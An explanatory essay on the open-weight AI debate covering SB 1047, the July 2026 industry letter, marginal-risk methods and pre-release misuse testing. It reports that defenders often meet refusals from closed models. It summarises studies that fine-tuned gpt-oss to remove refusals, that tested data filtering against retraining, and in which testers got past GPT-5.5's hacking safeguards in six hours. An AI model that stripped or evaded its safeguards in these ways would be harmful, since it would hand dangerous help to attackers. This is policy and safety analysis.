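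His allies have more to say about power. Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, told the Laude Institute that AI is "too powerful to just leave it to a few." According to Sources' *Fight to keep AI research open*, Anthropic had quietly sent some requests meant for its Fable model, including ones that looked like AI research, to a weaker model. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, objected that a single company felt entitled to decide who could use such a basic capability. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the investor Ben Horowitz discussed what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate.

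Supporters of SB 1047 share some of this fear. Yoshua Bengio, speaking at the same event as Stoica and Choi, said that AI could give one person, government or company a huge advantage, which would threaten democracy. He proposed research into safer systems and a global agreement on what countries may do with AI.

Investment in AI is concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Use is more spread out, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are people who like to compare models, and its figures don't include businesses that buy directly from OpenAI.

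Open weights also leave a few companies in control of the hardware. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Anyone who wants to run the strongest open models has to own or rent several servers. Krieger (2025), in *Breaking the silos*, pointed out that cloud companies decide which chips their customers can use, and argued for open clouds as well as open software. Customers can still move an open model from one cloud to another, or run a smaller one at home. Open weights reduce customers' dependence on model developers more than their dependence on the companies that sell chips and computing.

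### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, Washington was debating a ban on Chinese open models, which it later decided against. On July 24 a group of companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which resembles what Stoica had asked for at Columbia. They defended distillation as a widely used technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

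The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Arena, the new name of Stoica's LMArena. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Databricks, LMSYS, Inferact and SkyPilot, but not Anyscale. Only organizations signed, so Stoica's name does not appear, and he seems to have made no public comment on the letter. OpenAI signed after the first version came out, as Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported. Google also signed later, but Anthropic did not.

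Signing the letter does not commit anyone to releasing a model. Meta was among the first to sign, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that letting a few big companies control powerful closed models would be more dangerous. But Fast Company Middle East pointed out that Meta had by then largely abandoned its open Llama series and was investing in closed models called Muse Spark.

### Whether the releases will continue

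Meta's retreat is a serious problem for Stoica's argument, because shared parts are only useful if someone keeps making new ones. The blog post *Open Weight Durability*, written by a supporter of open models, attributes today's releases to temporary conditions, including heavy investment in AI, light regulation and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. Its author doubts that a Chinese lab would release a model that beat Claude or GPT.

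Several companies now release strong open-weight models, so the supply would continue if one of them stopped. Weights already released also protect customers from price increases. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, but other companies can run its published models and charge less. This protection fades as the models age. If every company stopped releasing weights, the four-month gap between open and closed models would grow to sixteen months within a year, even if closed labs only kept up their current pace.

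Companies would be more likely to keep releasing open models if doing so made them money. *Open Weight Durability* suggests that Nvidia could pay for open models because they give people a reason to buy its chips. It also mentions Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells further training of models as a service. Databricks had a similar reason for releasing DBRX, since it sells the tools that businesses use to run and adapt such models. It is still unknown whether this kind of revenue can pay for training frontier models.

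## Whether open weights raise the risk of misuse

Stoica has said very little in public about misuse. In his 2024 remark about transparent safety tests, he explained how openness might help people find a model's faults, but not what happens once someone with bad intentions has a copy.

Stoica had a chance to address this in an online debate on SB 1047 on September 12, 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024), the motion was that if the bill became law in its current form, "it will do more good than harm." The other speakers were Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the Data & Trust Alliance who had worked at Meta and Google; Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale; and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks's center backed the bill and in 2023 had organized a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear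 war. Carnegie did not say which side each speaker took. Its page has no transcript, and the video link no longer works.

The best guide to Stoica's position is therefore a short paper that he signed with 16 other researchers, including Fei-Fei Li.

### What Stoica signed on evidence and risk

On September 24, 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy," the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard." They did not define either phrase or say that the evidence for SB 1047 fell short, though they cited the fight over the bill as a sign that researchers disagree about the evidence.

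The paper concedes much more to the safety side than the veto letter does. The signatories expected far more powerful and risky models soon. They wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, and suggested a registry of capable models. They also proposed a blueprint matching policy responses to particular conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability, so that people who disagree about whether those conditions will occur could still agree on how to respond if they do. Risk studies, they wrote, would help to decide "whether to release a model," so Stoica signed a text that allows for keeping some models closed. They also asked for continuous monitoring of misuse after launch, which is much harder when the developer can't see who is running the model.

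In July 2025, all 17 of them, with three new co-authors, made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They acknowledged that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society vulnerable, and said policymakers should not stay idle in the meantime.

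### Measuring marginal risk

The signatories wanted researchers to study the marginal risk of AI models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had worked out how to do this for open models. Stoica was not among them, but seven of them later signed the September paper with him. Their method takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
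2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defenses, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm beyond that level.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital computers, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a yearly harm of $100 million. A company then releases an open model. Attempts rise to 1,200, and 3 percent would succeed, causing $180 million in harm. But hospitals use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, which lowers the success rate to 2.5 percent and the harm to $150 million. The release has added $50 million a year. Now suppose that criminals could have gotten much of the same help by tricking a closed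 model, and that this alone would have raised the harm to $140 million. Compared with that level, the release adds only $10 million a year.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study may still be right. They also applied the steps to two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had similar tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop.

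The method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, it does not compare the risks with the benefits, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of. Their reassuring result on software flaws also depends on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

### Releases that nobody can undo

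Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner for his work on deep learning, answered Li's criticism of SB 1047 in an August 2024 Fortune article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. Bengio (2024) described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but said he did not see it as an end in itself. He pointed to an open model that people were using to produce child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms prohibited this, but Bengio wrote that after the model's release "we can never go back." SB 1047 would probably not have covered that model, since image generators cost far less than $100 million to train and the bill did not address that kind of harm. The case does show that a license can do little to prevent misuse after a model is released.

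Criminals don't have to be engineers to misuse a released model, because one skilled team can remove its safeguards and post the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). One of the two organizations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, itself makes the open-weight GLM models. Tse and colleagues also offered some reassurance that the largest models take so much computing power to run and modify that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

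Bengio and three other professors, who wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, were more worried about timing. They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some catastrophic ones could emerge "within years, rather than decades." They argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That argument is overstated, because a company would have to pay for tests and lawyers even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

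Dario Amodei does not support banning open-weight models, though he is often taken for an opponent of them. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the industry letter defending open models. In a post that Anthropic published that month, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate,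 as Stoica does on the other side.

### Tests of what attackers could do

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

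The modified model refused almost no requests and lost none of its general ability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models compared, but usually by a small margin. In the hacking tests, no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions stayed below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help toward a known threat.

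OpenAI was evaluating its own product. It gave the extra training only to its own model, so the study understates what an attacker could do with rival open models. As a result, gpt-oss appears to add more risk than it did, and open models in general appear less dangerous than they are.

The study also shows that refusal training is a weak protection. A more promising idea is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter took out 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They still performed poorly on the missing material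 after the researchers trained them on it for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

This is the best evidence that a developer can make open weights safer in a lasting way, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Partial filtering may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on its biology scores. Filtering looks even harder for hacking, because finding flaws in code is part of ordinary programming.

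### Open models in 2026

Open models have since become much better at biology. Reflection AI, an American developer, tested its first open-weight model, Beam, against 12 other open models. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, includes four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
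|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology laboratory work | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test. But the test measures how well models answer questions, so the scores don't show how much a model would help a novice grow a virus. Researchers can measure that more directly by giving some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing how they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials as the direct way to test for marginal benefit to an attacker, but calls the whole field of misuse evaluation "methodologically immature."

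Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited," meaning that it did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. The rating is reasonable by that standard, since GLM-5.2 scored 60.7 percent on the pathogen test, almost the same as Beam. According to its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta similarly released a coding model's weights because the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present.

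Small increases in risk can add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing harm. If ten releases in a row each added the full 10 percent, $100 million in yearly harm would grow to about $259 million, even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk. Tse and colleagues repeated the warning, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

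Tse and colleagues cite that report, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) with contributions from more than 100 experts, for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions two findings on hacking that don't distinguish open models from closed ones: an AI agent placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major 2025 competition, and underground markets sell ready-made AI attack tools.

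Models' hacking ability has also improved quickly. Every model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study failed the simulated network attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that a year later, OpenAI delayed its closed model Astra because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, one with similar abilities will follow soon. Kapoor and colleagues' low risk estimate for software flaws was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is no longer reliable.

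### What defenders of open models reply

Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its closed model in a cyberattack. According to Fortune (2025), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed Anthropic's warning as a way to get lawmakers to limit open models. In 2026 testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

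These failures reduce the advantage of closed models but do not remove it. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness in GPT-5.5, although the testers could not confirm that the final version worked. The developer of an open model can fix the next version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

Supporters also argue that open models help people defend against misuse. Safety researchers need weights for much of their work, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own filtered models so that others could study them. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines and adapt it to their systems. Axios reported that many defenders were getting refusals from closed models, which often can't distinguish defenders from attackers. OpenAI responded by giving approved defenders a less restricted model, but a small hospital's IT department may not be among them.

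How well this argument holds depends on the kind of attack. A software company that finds a flaw can sometimes fix it within hours, though its customers may take months to install the update. Amodei doubts that the same holds in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines and treatments take years. Open models could therefore help defenders more than attackers in computer security but do the opposite in biology.

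Another objection is that California cannot control what foreign developers release. Stoica does not appear to have made it, but TIME reported that opponents of SB 1047 thought the bill would let China take the lead. Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters. It would have reached a foreign company with customers in the state, but done little about one that only posted weights online from abroad. The objection is stronger now that the leading open models are Chinese. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

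*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open weights "an area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened a paid service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations, though no California law required it to release the model this way.

### The facts and the burden of proof

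Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could settle. They could test how much the best open models help novices with biology, repeat the filtering experiment on a large model with a well-funded attacker, and measure whether security teams or criminals gain more from a new release. Stoica's co-signers and Amodei both want more testing before release, and they could accept the same results.

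They would still disagree about what to do when the results are unclear. The September 2024 paper puts the burden of proof on those who want strict rules, while Bengio and colleagues put more of it on the companies building the models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the paper and quotes it alongside Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kind of regulation until the marginal risks were understood. Stoica and his co-signers were less categorical than Casado, since they favored immediate transparency rules. But a high standard of evidence can delay other regulation in much the same way if nobody specifies what evidence would be enough.

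Waiting for observed harm hardly works for rare disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 10,000, and that a release doubles it. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the release adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. The chance of ten years passing without a pandemic is 99.8 percent with the release and 99.9 percent without it, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence of whether the release had raised the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which grew out of Newsom's veto, counts modeling and prediction as evidence along with observed harm.

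This does not mean a developer should withhold every model that might be dangerous, because predictions of disaster can also be wrong. A company that withholds its weights can release them later, but it cannot take them back after release. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a hospital is hacked through a flaw that an open model would have helped it find. The blueprint Stoica endorsed would address this by setting the response before anyone knows the test results. Tse and colleagues have drafted something similar for open weights, with full release for low-risk models, restricted or gradual release for medium-risk models, and no release for the most dangerous. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, so an ability that is safe to offer in a closed model might be enough to prevent an open release.
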